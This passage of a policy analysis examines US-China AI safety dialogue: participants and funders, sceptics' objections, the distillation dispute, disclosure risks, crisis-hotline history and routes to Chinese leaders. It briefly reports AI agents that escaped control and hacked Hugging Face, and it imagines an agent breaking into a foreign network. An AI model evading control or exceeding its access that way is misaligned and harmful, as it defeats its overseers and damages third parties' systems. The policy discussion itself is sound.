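Chinese companies have been slower to act on such work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported after the 2025 conference that no Chinese signatory of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments in 2025. Concordia can publish a framework and measure models against it, but it cannot make developers comply.

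### Who is invited, and who pays

One of the sharpest criticisms of these channels comes partly from a participant, Sun Chenghao, who belongs to the Tsinghua team that meets with Brookings. After the Geneva talks, he and Xu complained in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with very few technical experts or people from industry. They argued that this led to too much attention to geopolitics and too little to the technical side of safety. The makeup of the Tsinghua team supports their complaint, as does NCUSCR's 2025 delegation list, on which none of the eight Americans is listed as working for a laboratory that builds frontier models.

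Having technical experts in the group matters more for conveying a forecast than for avoiding a war. A retired colonel can judge whether an AI mistake might escalate a naval incident, but the group needs someone who has run AI tests to judge whether a score means that AI will soon automate research.

The scientists' meetings have the right expertise, but their organisers choose people who already take extreme risks seriously, and the same people keep returning. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 members of the steering committee for a scientific exchange on AI safety held in Singapore in May. At least eight of them, including Yao, Zhang, Xue and Tse, had already signed an IDAIS statement. Their agreement shows that respected scientists in both countries share a set of worries, but it is weak evidence of how common those worries are among Chinese engineers who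 are never invited.

Private donors pay for much of this. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, and Berggruen also hosted the scientists in Venice. Private money lets the experts meet when neither government wants to be seen paying for the trip. It also makes the talks depend on a few donors' interest and gives hosts a reason to overstate their influence. Brookings stresses its independence, and nothing suggests that a donor dictated the experts' conclusions. But Forrest's praise for what the glossary achieved comes from a sponsor of the project.

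Some organisers are inviting a wider range of participants. On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, with evaluation and standards on the agenda. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists co-hosts including CISS, which has security scholars, and the Tsinghua institute where Yao's computer scientists work.

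## The case against relying on dialogue

Many people in Washington and Beijing, including the U.S. official who runs the talks, think the talks are a mistake or a distraction. Inviting more engineers would not satisfy them.

### Staying ahead

Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," ranking that danger above safety and job losses. He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

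This argument is strongest if AI will soon do most AI research. A lead of a few months could then widen by itself until the other country could not catch up. In that case, officials should spend their time on chips, electricity and laboratory security. Briefings might even do harm by showing Chinese planners where to invest.

But the American lead in AI is small, and it does not protect Americans from Chinese accidents. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, which probably understates the American lead on long, difficult tasks. The paper also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that leading Chinese models were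 only months behind. If that is still roughly right, Chinese developers will soon be running systems like today's American ones, and it is in the United States' interest that they know what to expect.

Bessent evidently thinks the United States can compete with China on AI and talk to it at the same time. If Beijing is willing to talk because of the American lead, Washington has reason both to keep that lead and to use it. Some members of Congress want more dialogue. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats published *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) two days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York.

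### Chips as the price of talking

Other sceptics worry about what Beijing wants in return. In Geneva, the Chinese delegates objected to American technology restrictions and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The Fudan paper calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. An American hawk would conclude that Beijing wants technology concessions in exchange for its cooperation.

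US policymakers sometimes complain that they have to make concessions just to get a dialogue, according to *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The brief cites Republicans on the House Select Committee on China and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

The best evidence for this complaint comes from the Beijing summit in May 2026. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip. According to Fudan University, each company could buy up to 75,000. Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up" with Xi, then said they did.

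However, the sales also have a commercial explanation. Export rules issued in January had already set terms for them, including a share of the revenue for the US government. And if Beijing was bargaining for these chips, it has shown little interest in buying them. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, AsiaOne reported.

American policy has since moved the other way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, called for a "complete ban" on sales of advanced chips, and the Senate's defence bill already contained several measures to tighten controls. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected tougher controls but thought the talks would survive them. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke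 thought the scandal had ended "already faint hopes" of cooperation.

Events so far fit MacCarthy's forecast better, though they do not fully bear it out. The Commerce Department tightened the controls four days later, but the presidents still met that week, and Bessent said they did not discuss the Huang allegations. Nobody has confirmed, however, that the separate AI round took place. There is no public sign that Washington has traded chips for talks or that Beijing has made chips a condition for attending.

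### Talks as a reward

Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a former chairman of the select committee, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win its competition with China, not manage it. They thought the Biden administration had let its wish for calmer relations interfere with that goal. Applied to AI, the argument is that by holding meetings, the United States gives Beijing the standing of an equal partner and asks for nothing in return.

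Chinese commentary lends this some support. The Fudan paper says that Washington has for the first time publicly acknowledged China as a competitor "on equal footing". There is also little sign that the Geneva talks improved anyone's conduct. American agencies say that Chinese companies had begun copying US models on a large scale by late 2024, within months of the talks.

A technical working group adds little to the standing that Xi already gets from this year's summits, and sharing a forecast with Beijing can be worthwhile even if Beijing promises nothing. But sceptics can fairly object that there is no public example of such a briefing changing a Chinese decision.

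Chinese thinking about AI risks is changing, but it is hard to say how much of the change is due to dialogue. MacCarthy points to a new report on frontier AI safety from a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with the CAC. The report describes risks in much the same terms as Western specialists. Its drafters could have picked up those terms from meetings with foreigners or from reading their papers.

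### The dispute over copied models

The main quarrel between the two countries over AI in 2026 was about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers everywhere use the technique on their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission, because the competitors get some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of a subscription.

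In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which means training on their outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reported. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that copying can strip out a model's guardrails. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, which a House committee had just advanced, that would authorise sanctions on those responsible.

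The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights anyone can download. Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for distillation. Several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Beijing replied that many American companies had trained on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

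In a joint advisory on 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of interactions, according to MeriTalk. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies.

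The dispute did not stop the New York talks, which went ahead twelve days later, but it may have made them less useful for conveying a forecast. Kratsios, the obvious American to talk to MOST, had accused a leading Chinese laboratory of theft without showing the proof. If he told MOST that unpublished American test results pointed to a dramatic change next year, its scientists could reasonably ask for better evidence than he offered in July.

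### Beijing's doubts

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American warnings about AI are part of an effort to hold China back. After the September advisory, Liu Wei, who runs an engineering laboratory in Beijing and belongs to the Chinese team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said that Washington habitually presents commercial competition as a security threat to justify more sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Seven years of meetings with American experts have evidently not removed this suspicion, even among participants.

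Americans have given Chinese readers good reasons to distrust their motives. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper warning that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in US export controls to narrow the gap with US laboratories to a few months. The company argues for restricting Chinese access to chips while also supplying some of the most alarming evidence about AI's dangers. Fudan University quotes Bessent as saying that the United States would put "U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world", and concludes that Washington wants to use the dialogue to spread its own rules.

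A self-serving warning can still be true. Despite the suspicion it expresses, the Fudan paper favours continuing the dialogue, because both countries want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. American officials could make the warning easier to believe by keeping it separate from boasts about winning, but Bessent has rarely done so.

Chinese researchers also object that they cannot assess the safety of a model they cannot use. This complaint has some force. American evaluators can download and test Kimi K3, but the leading American models are closed, so a Chinese institute has to rely on what the developer publishes. Even allies have had trouble getting access. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report from September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The experts they interviewed warned that restricting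 exchanges on models and testing would damage safety evaluation.

Without access to an American model, Chinese experts can't confirm that it is safe. They can still judge a forecast, because the trend it describes should also appear in Chinese models some months later. Supervised access would be more convincing, but no American laboratory is likely to offer it after a year of accusations about distillation.

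Beijing prefers the United Nations partly for reasons of power. China-US Focus explains the preference as a way to keep American companies or the US government from dominating the rules, and to win support from developing countries that have no leading AI firms. The preference also has a principled basis, since AI systems built in two countries will affect all the others.

The principle doesn't require Beijing to avoid bilateral talks, and the MFA hasn't treated it that way. Asked in September whether the new dialogue marked a shift towards the American model, spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). A forecast makes no rules, so it doesn't have to compete with the UN. An American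 delegate who accepted a sentence about the UN's role could probably move on to the forecast within minutes, but Kratsios's hostility to global governance makes even that sentence awkward to accept.

### What experts can safely discuss

Expert dialogues could also give away secrets. Guest and Williams examine two ways this might happen. One is proliferation, when participants spread knowledge of how to build systems with dangerous abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, when participants reveal how advanced a country's systems are when its government wanted to keep that confidential.

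Sharing safety work can spread AI capabilities because some of it also makes models better. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to misbehave but also more useful to whoever owns it, including a military. Participants can also reveal information indirectly. If an American mentions that a laboratory has started testing whether its models can help someone develop biological weapons, a Chinese participant might infer, rightly or wrongly, that the laboratory has a model capable enough to need the test.

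Guest and Williams sort topics by whether participants would need non-public information to discuss them. They treat published research as low-risk and are more cautious about technical details or unreleased systems.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices | Lessons from outside audits and risk assessments | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
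| National policy | How each country regulates AI | A government's plans for AI development |
| International rules | Red lines, new institutions, which risks need joint action | Dangers seen only in unreleased systems |
| Keeping AI from third parties | Norms on what researchers publish | How laboratories protect their model files |
| Safety research | How AI systems interact, how to limit power-seeking, how to detect odd behaviour | Training methods that also make models more capable |
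| Model evaluation | Rules for audits; tests of whether a model can evade human control | Tests of offensive abilities, such as help with bioweapons |

The last row is the most useful for today's talks but also the most dated. Guest and Williams reasoned in 2024 that a rival could easily weaponise an ability to design pathogens, but hardly a model's ability to escape its owner's control. They did see some risk, since tests of autonomy can help developers build better agents. The incidents of 2026 weaken that distinction. When OpenAI's runaway agents hacked Hugging Face, they evaded control and attacked a computer network in the same act. Experts can still compare how they contain agents and spot escapes, but they should be more careful with the test tasks.

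A forecast of next year's AI would draw on higher-risk information, because the best evidence comes from unreleased systems and government plans. Unintended disclosure is less of a problem in official talks, because an administration that clears a forecast for Beijing has decided what to reveal. The danger is greater in unofficial meetings, where a laboratory employee might share internal results to build trust.

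It is unclear whether revealing capabilities speeds up a race. Guest and Williams compare two formal models. In one, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only when a small lead brings a much larger chance of winning. People who expect AI to automate its own development tend to believe that this condition holds, so they have reason to worry about disclosure under either model. But security agencies often assume the worst about rivals, and accurate information could correct an exaggerated fear.

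The brief leaves out espionage against people who attend, which may be the more practical threat. It also warns that sharing a safety filter could do harm even if no military secrets leak. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that Americans share to block requests for weapons could also help a Chinese company block political speech.

### The record of the crisis lines

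The AI incident channel has several predecessors. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists a presidential line from 1998, a line between the defence ministries from 2008 and a line for incidents in space from 2015 (RSIS, 2023). President Bill Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, but Pakistan went ahead with the tests.

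On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The direct line between the two presidents already existed, but the US ambassador and the Chinese foreign ministry were mainly responsible for ending the crisis, with a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry". Lyle Morris, who worked on China at the Pentagon, said he feared this kind of incident would happen again, in an Associated Press story carried by Setopati.

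The defence line has a poor record too. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, and the United States called on the line. "No one answered. It just rang," the Pentagon adviser Kristen Gunness recalled in another Associated Press story, carried by The Standard. The two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart, according to War on the Rocks.

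In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin called within hours to explain the shootdown and ease tensions, but his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, declined to speak to him, as Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reported. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

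The military line worked in the autumn of 2020, when Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not planning to start a crisis with China before the election. But that call came before any incident. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing was already angry, and it probably left calls unanswered as a protest. Michael Green, who advised on Asia at the National Security Council, gives a more general reason in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. He says China's military has never been interested in such channels because they might normalise American behaviour that it considers provocative.

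If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would be the injured party, as it felt it was in the balloon incident, and might refuse to answer when Washington used the AI incident channel to explain. China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" for this reason in 2024.

The two governments could avoid the problem by using a channel that doesn't depend on a conversation between senior people. A written notice listing the agent's network addresses and the time it escaped, sent to a technical team that is always on duty, would help Chinese defenders even if no minister replied. Monthly test messages would show whether anyone was reading the notices. This channel also has an advantage over the defence line, because Chinese cyber responders have their own reasons to want the information. But nothing in the record suggests that Washington should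 count on a quick answer, least of all when it is asking Beijing to explain what a Chinese model has done.

### Harm so far, and what Washington might learn

There is little public evidence that AI talks have caused harm. Guest and Williams explain how leaks could happen but cite no case in which an AI dialogue caused one. The distillation campaigns, the best-documented transfer of American AI capabilities to China, ran through customer accounts and required no contact between American and Chinese officials or experts. The US advisory describes companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and disguised where their requests came from.

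The lack of known leaks is only mildly reassuring. A government that learned something valuable at a meeting would keep quiet about it, and the official talks have been too few and too general to reveal much. The risk of leaks will grow if the talks move on to testing methods, as Bessent proposed in November.

Some former US officials argue that Americans stand to learn more from dialogue than they lose. At an Asia Society event in July, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. She said a country that stays away does not get the chance to understand the other's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit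 it".

Chu's argument is a good answer to Americans who see talks as a gift to Beijing, but it has two problems. First, Chinese officials can read it too, and an American who publicly values dialogue as a way to find weaknesses to exploit confirms their suspicions. Second, if Americans learn from a meeting how Chinese laboratories are doing, the Chinese probably learn something similar about American ones, so the benefit depends on which side prepares better and which has more to hide. The United States may learn more about government intentions, since Chinese policymaking is much harder to follow from outside, while China may learn more about technology, since the leading American models are closed.

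Cutting contact also has drawbacks. In July 2026, as the Moonshot dispute broke out, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The advisers missed a chance to question the companies just as Washington was deciding what to do about them.

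## Whether messages reach China's decision-makers

American officials cannot see what happens to a message after a meeting. In Asia Society's view, what matters most is who inside the Chinese system can make AI "legible to Xi". Scholars know a good deal about how advice reaches China's leaders, but very little about which advice on AI has reached them.

### What outsiders cannot see

China's organisation charts are public, but authority doesn't always follow them. Some lines on Sheehan's chart show control that exists only on paper, and others show control that exists in practice but not on paper. Party committees inside the ministries add another chain of command. Americans can therefore easily address the wrong body, and specialists misjudge the system too. A 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper suggested that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) might become more prominent in AI governance.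 MOST has since lost ground on regulation, so an American who had cultivated ties with it to discuss AI governance would have chosen the wrong ministry.

People below Xi also shape China's AI policy. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that top leaders sometimes gave general guidance, but that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and technology companies did most to shape the country's first AI rules. A forecast sent only to the Politburo could miss the people who turn ideas into specific rules.

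Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, so Americans might leave the NDRC out, or brief it and wrongly assume the other ministries have heard. Translated accounts can also omit a coordinator. When the commerce ministry described September's talks in New York, CCTV's Chinese report named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leads in the AI dialogue, but the English account in Global Times left them out.

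Outsiders see mainly the results of competition between Chinese agencies. The CAC alone issued the draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but four agencies signed the final version that December. Outsiders can't see what the other three asked for, so they can mistake one agency's act for a decision by China. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. The notice might have been routine technical work or one agency's bid for a larger role in AI security, but an American could read it as the leadership's retaliation in the distillation dispute.

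China's security services and armed forces say very little in public about frontier AI. Outsiders look for clues, such as the March 2026 removal of Liu Guozhi, a former head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members. Americans who hear only from Chinese civilians may assume that the whole state shares those civilians' worries about losing control of AI. With so little information, they may also assume the worst and conclude that the military is racing ahead regardless of the danger.

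Outsiders cannot tell how freely a Chinese counterpart is speaking. According to MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, scholars at Chinese think tanks face pressure to gain more influence while staying within propaganda red lines, and they often deliver Beijing's messages at Track 1.5 meetings. Xiao noted in September that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, which gives a cautious participant another reason to stick to familiar phrases.

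Americans can easily mistake a stock phrase for a position. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable". Chinese officials have long used that phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and in that sense it is an argument for buying fewer American chips. Someone worried about runaway AI agents might instead take it as a promise to keep machines under human control. Dismissing all such phrases as empty would also be a mistake, because the leadership sometimes changes their wording on purpose.

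All of these errors are more likely because, as Sheehan observes, the people easiest to meet often lack power. An American may spend a week in Beijing having frank conversations with Tsinghua's scholars and still have no idea what Cai Qi's staff think.

### The routes upwards

Scholars and technical experts are still worth talking to, because they have established ways of sending advice to leaders they rarely meet.

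On paper, the shortest route for a message is from an agency to the Party commission it serves. The CAC reports to Cai Qi's commission and MOST to Ding Xuexiang's. These links are well documented, but the reports themselves are secret. Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top quickly, but it bases this on Cai's position rather than on any assessment that outsiders have traced.

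Researchers know more about internal reference reports (*neican*), confidential papers written for officials. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* explains that the present reporting system dates from 1985. Provincial Party offices, Xinhua, and selected companies and institutions send reports every day to the Party's General Office, which Cai directs. Each report briefly describes an issue, suggests solutions and identifies who could act. The General Office selects material from these reports and combines it into classified journals for senior figures. A leader who wants something done writes a comment (*pishi*) in response.

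An American forecast would have to fit this format. A Chinese scholar could use it more easily if it came with a one-page summary of what is likely to happen and when, what evidence supports the forecast, and which Chinese body could check it.

Chinese scholars have a strong motive to send such reports. China Media Project's *Written Comment* says a senior official's comment can push a proposal through the system. Some universities and think tanks value a comment from the provincial level or above as highly as an article in a core academic journal. But this reward also gives scholars a reason to tell leaders what they want to hear, so they could turn a warning about automated AI research into a plea for more computing power.

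The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* presents political scientist Wang Shaoguang's research on how internal reference reports reached top leaders outside the normal hierarchy. His cases show that reports can reach leaders this way, but not how often, because a report that nobody read is unlikely to become a case study. It is also unclear whether any report based on an American AI forecast has ever done so.

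The influence of expert committees is easier to trace because they publish their work. In 2021 a MOST advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Xi made the same demand in Shanghai in July 2026 and again when he met Trump in Shenzhen. This is one of the clearest public cases of a leader's remarks matching an earlier expert text. But Xi's remarks came five years after the norms, and the committee may have been repeating a principle that officials already favoured.

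Experts lecture China's top leaders in person at Politburo study sessions, but Singer and colleagues count only two sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. State media published the topics, the lecturers' names and summaries of Xi's remarks, but not the lectures. The 2025 readout included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Outsiders don't know who chose the lecturers or whether the lectures changed anyone's mind. The AI sessions were also more than six years apart, which is too infrequent for delivering a forecast about the next year.

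Public debate may be the most accessible route for Americans, and it is the best documented. In his 2024 paper, Sheehan traced the terms and requirements in finished regulations back to their origins. A 2020 magazine article about how delivery companies' algorithms exploited and endangered their riders caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to the algorithm rules. Technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". Chinese academics, journalists and state media also studied foreign ideas, including New York City's requirements on algorithmic transparency.

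An American forecast could therefore reach the people who draft Chinese rules without any dialogue, if Washington published it in Chinese with the evidence. But the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

### How China got an AI safety association

CnAISDA's creation is the best available test of whether a foreign message can change what Beijing does. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. A year later, the Biden administration was due to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts had told China that the network would not consider including it unless it had its own institute.

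At a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported that in July Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to set one up so that it could join the international network of such institutes. The Party's Central Committee called that month for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not mention an institute, but some people took the decision as a sign that the leadership might support one.

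Several groups then competed to become China's AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* used open sources to identify the organisations doing similar work, and it covered most of CnAISDA's eventual members. In September Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This matches the Chinese name CnAISDA used when it appeared five months later, but outsiders who saw the slide had no way to tell which of the rival bids would win.

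The association debuted in Paris in February 2025, too late for the network's first meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's attempt to gain a seat after being left out at the start.

The association Beijing created was much less than a new testing agency. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget in mid-2025, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. The association used Tsinghua's address, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. In *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, Geopolitechs described a loose network without a secretariat and suspected that the government had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

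Foreigners and Chinese experts therefore seem to have influenced whether China had a counterpart, but not how much power it received. The foreign message was easy to act on because it set a condition for joining a group, there was a meeting to prepare for, and Beijing could respond with little effort by bringing existing institutions together. The experts who argued for a counterpart also gained a more prominent platform. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. Beijing would get no similar reward for acting on a forecast that AI will soon do most AI research.

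Even this influence is uncertain. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and China might have copied them without foreign advice. Most of what is known about the bureaucratic debate comes from interviews, and people who wanted an institute may have exaggerated how much persuasion mattered.

There is less evidence that the association has changed policy at home. Singer and colleagues thought Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session might reflect the influence of the association's members. That is possible, but the session came only two months after the association's launch, and the lecturer was not one of the four people they profile as its builders. According to AI Frontiers, the association reissued Chinese companies' earlier safety commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original version,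 did not sign the new one.

Eight months passed between the panel in Beijing and the launch in Paris, even though the idea had prominent supporters and cost little. A forecast about the next twelve months would lose most of its value after a similar delay.

### What happens at each hand-off

A message can be unlikely to reach China's leaders even if each person along the way will probably pass it on. Suppose an American explains a forecast to a Tsinghua scholar. The scholar may pass it to an official at MOST, the official may write a report, and an editor at the General Office may select that report for the leaders. If each of the three has a 0.6 probability of passing the message on, it reaches the leaders about 22 per cent of the time. The 0.6 is invented, because nobody has measured the real probabilities.

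| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| One route through three people | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Two independent routes of three people | 1 − (1 − 0.216)² | 38.5% |
| Two routes that end at the same third person | [1 − (1 − 0.36)²] × 0.6 | 35.4% |
| One route through two people | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36.0% |

A second route helps a good deal, even when both routes end at the same gatekeeper. In that case, the message has a 59 per cent chance of reaching the gatekeeper by at least one route, and the gatekeeper then makes a single decision. Finding a scholar who can write directly for the General Office helps about as much, because it removes one person from the chain.

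The shared gatekeeper matters far more if that person is reluctant. If the chance that the gatekeeper passes the message on at the last step is only 0.2, two routes deliver it just 12 per cent of the time, and adding more routes cannot raise that above 20 per cent. This could be a problem in Beijing, because internal reference reports and the regulator's assessments both go to offices under Cai Qi.

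The calculation also assumes that the routes fail independently, but a political quarrel can make everyone cautious at once. If new sanctions cut each person's chance of passing the message on to 30 per cent, one route would succeed 2.7 per cent of the time and two independent routes 5.3 per cent. If relations were better and each person's chance were 90 per cent, a single route would succeed 73 per cent of the time. An official might therefore gain more by choosing the right month than by finding another contact.

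A message can also arrive without the details that made it useful. If three people pass it on in turn, and each keeps both the date and the evidence four times in five, about half of the messages that reach the leaders will still contain both. From the rest, the leaders might learn only that Americans expect rapid progress, which they have heard before. A written Chinese summary that each person can copy should reduce this loss.

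### Signs that a message arrived

American officials could look for their own ideas in Chinese standards and regulations. Sheehan's method of tracing terms backwards is useful for this, but similar wording can have several causes. In November 2025, the experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue met in Dubai to discuss how to grade AI risks and what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). TC260's Framework 2.0 covers both subjects, but TC260 published it two months before the Dubai meeting, so the meeting can't explain the overlap. The Chinese experts may have brought the state's categories to the dialogue, and both groups may have drawn on the same foreign research.

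The incident channel is another example. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May 2026 Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, both recommended ways for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Their recommendations may have made it easier for Beijing to accept Bessent's proposal in September, but hotlines are a standard idea in diplomacy.

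Matching wording would be stronger evidence that the message got through if the forecast included an unusual detail. For example, CAISI might report progress as the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks with AI, divided by the cost of having people do them. If MOST later used the same ratio in a planning document, coincidence would be a less likely explanation, though MOST could have taken the ratio from a published American report rather than from the meeting.

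State media can give an earlier signal. Just before the Beijing summit in May, *People's Daily* called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and a challenge that China and the United States share. But Sheehan notes that state media sometimes prepare readers for a coming policy and sometimes explain one that officials have already chosen. An article that appears soon after an American briefing may be unrelated to it.

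Changes in China's delegation are harder to interpret. A department for North American affairs led the Chinese side in Geneva, and He Lifeng led it in New York. Beijing may have decided that AI needed a more senior lead, but a simpler explanation is that Washington had put Bessent in charge and He Lifeng was already his counterpart. More technical specialists at the next round would be a better sign, but they might attend because their agency had won a dispute with other agencies, or because Beijing wanted the delegation to look serious.

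Follow-up questions are probably the most useful sign, because someone has to study a message before asking a good question about it. If MOST wrote three weeks after a briefing to ask how CAISI had chosen the human researchers in its comparison, a specialist had almost certainly read the file, though the minister might still know nothing about it. Detailed questions can also be an attempt to learn how American agencies test models. Silence may mean only that nobody had permission to reply.

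The lack of any public sign that a message reached China's decision-makers proves little, because the best result for an American forecast might be a classified Chinese report with a leader's comment on it. Washington would probably never see the report or the comment.

### What Beijing cannot see in Washington

Chinese officials have a similar problem with the United States, partly because so many Americans speak about AI policy in public. After the May summit, Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of its three most important achievements and said they could begin within four to eight weeks. Asia Society noted that Washington issued no official statement to match Beijing's announcement of the dialogue. The first talks took place about four months later. Chinese officials would have been misled if they had relied on Bessent's timetable or taken the lack of a statement as a sign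 that Washington had lost interest.

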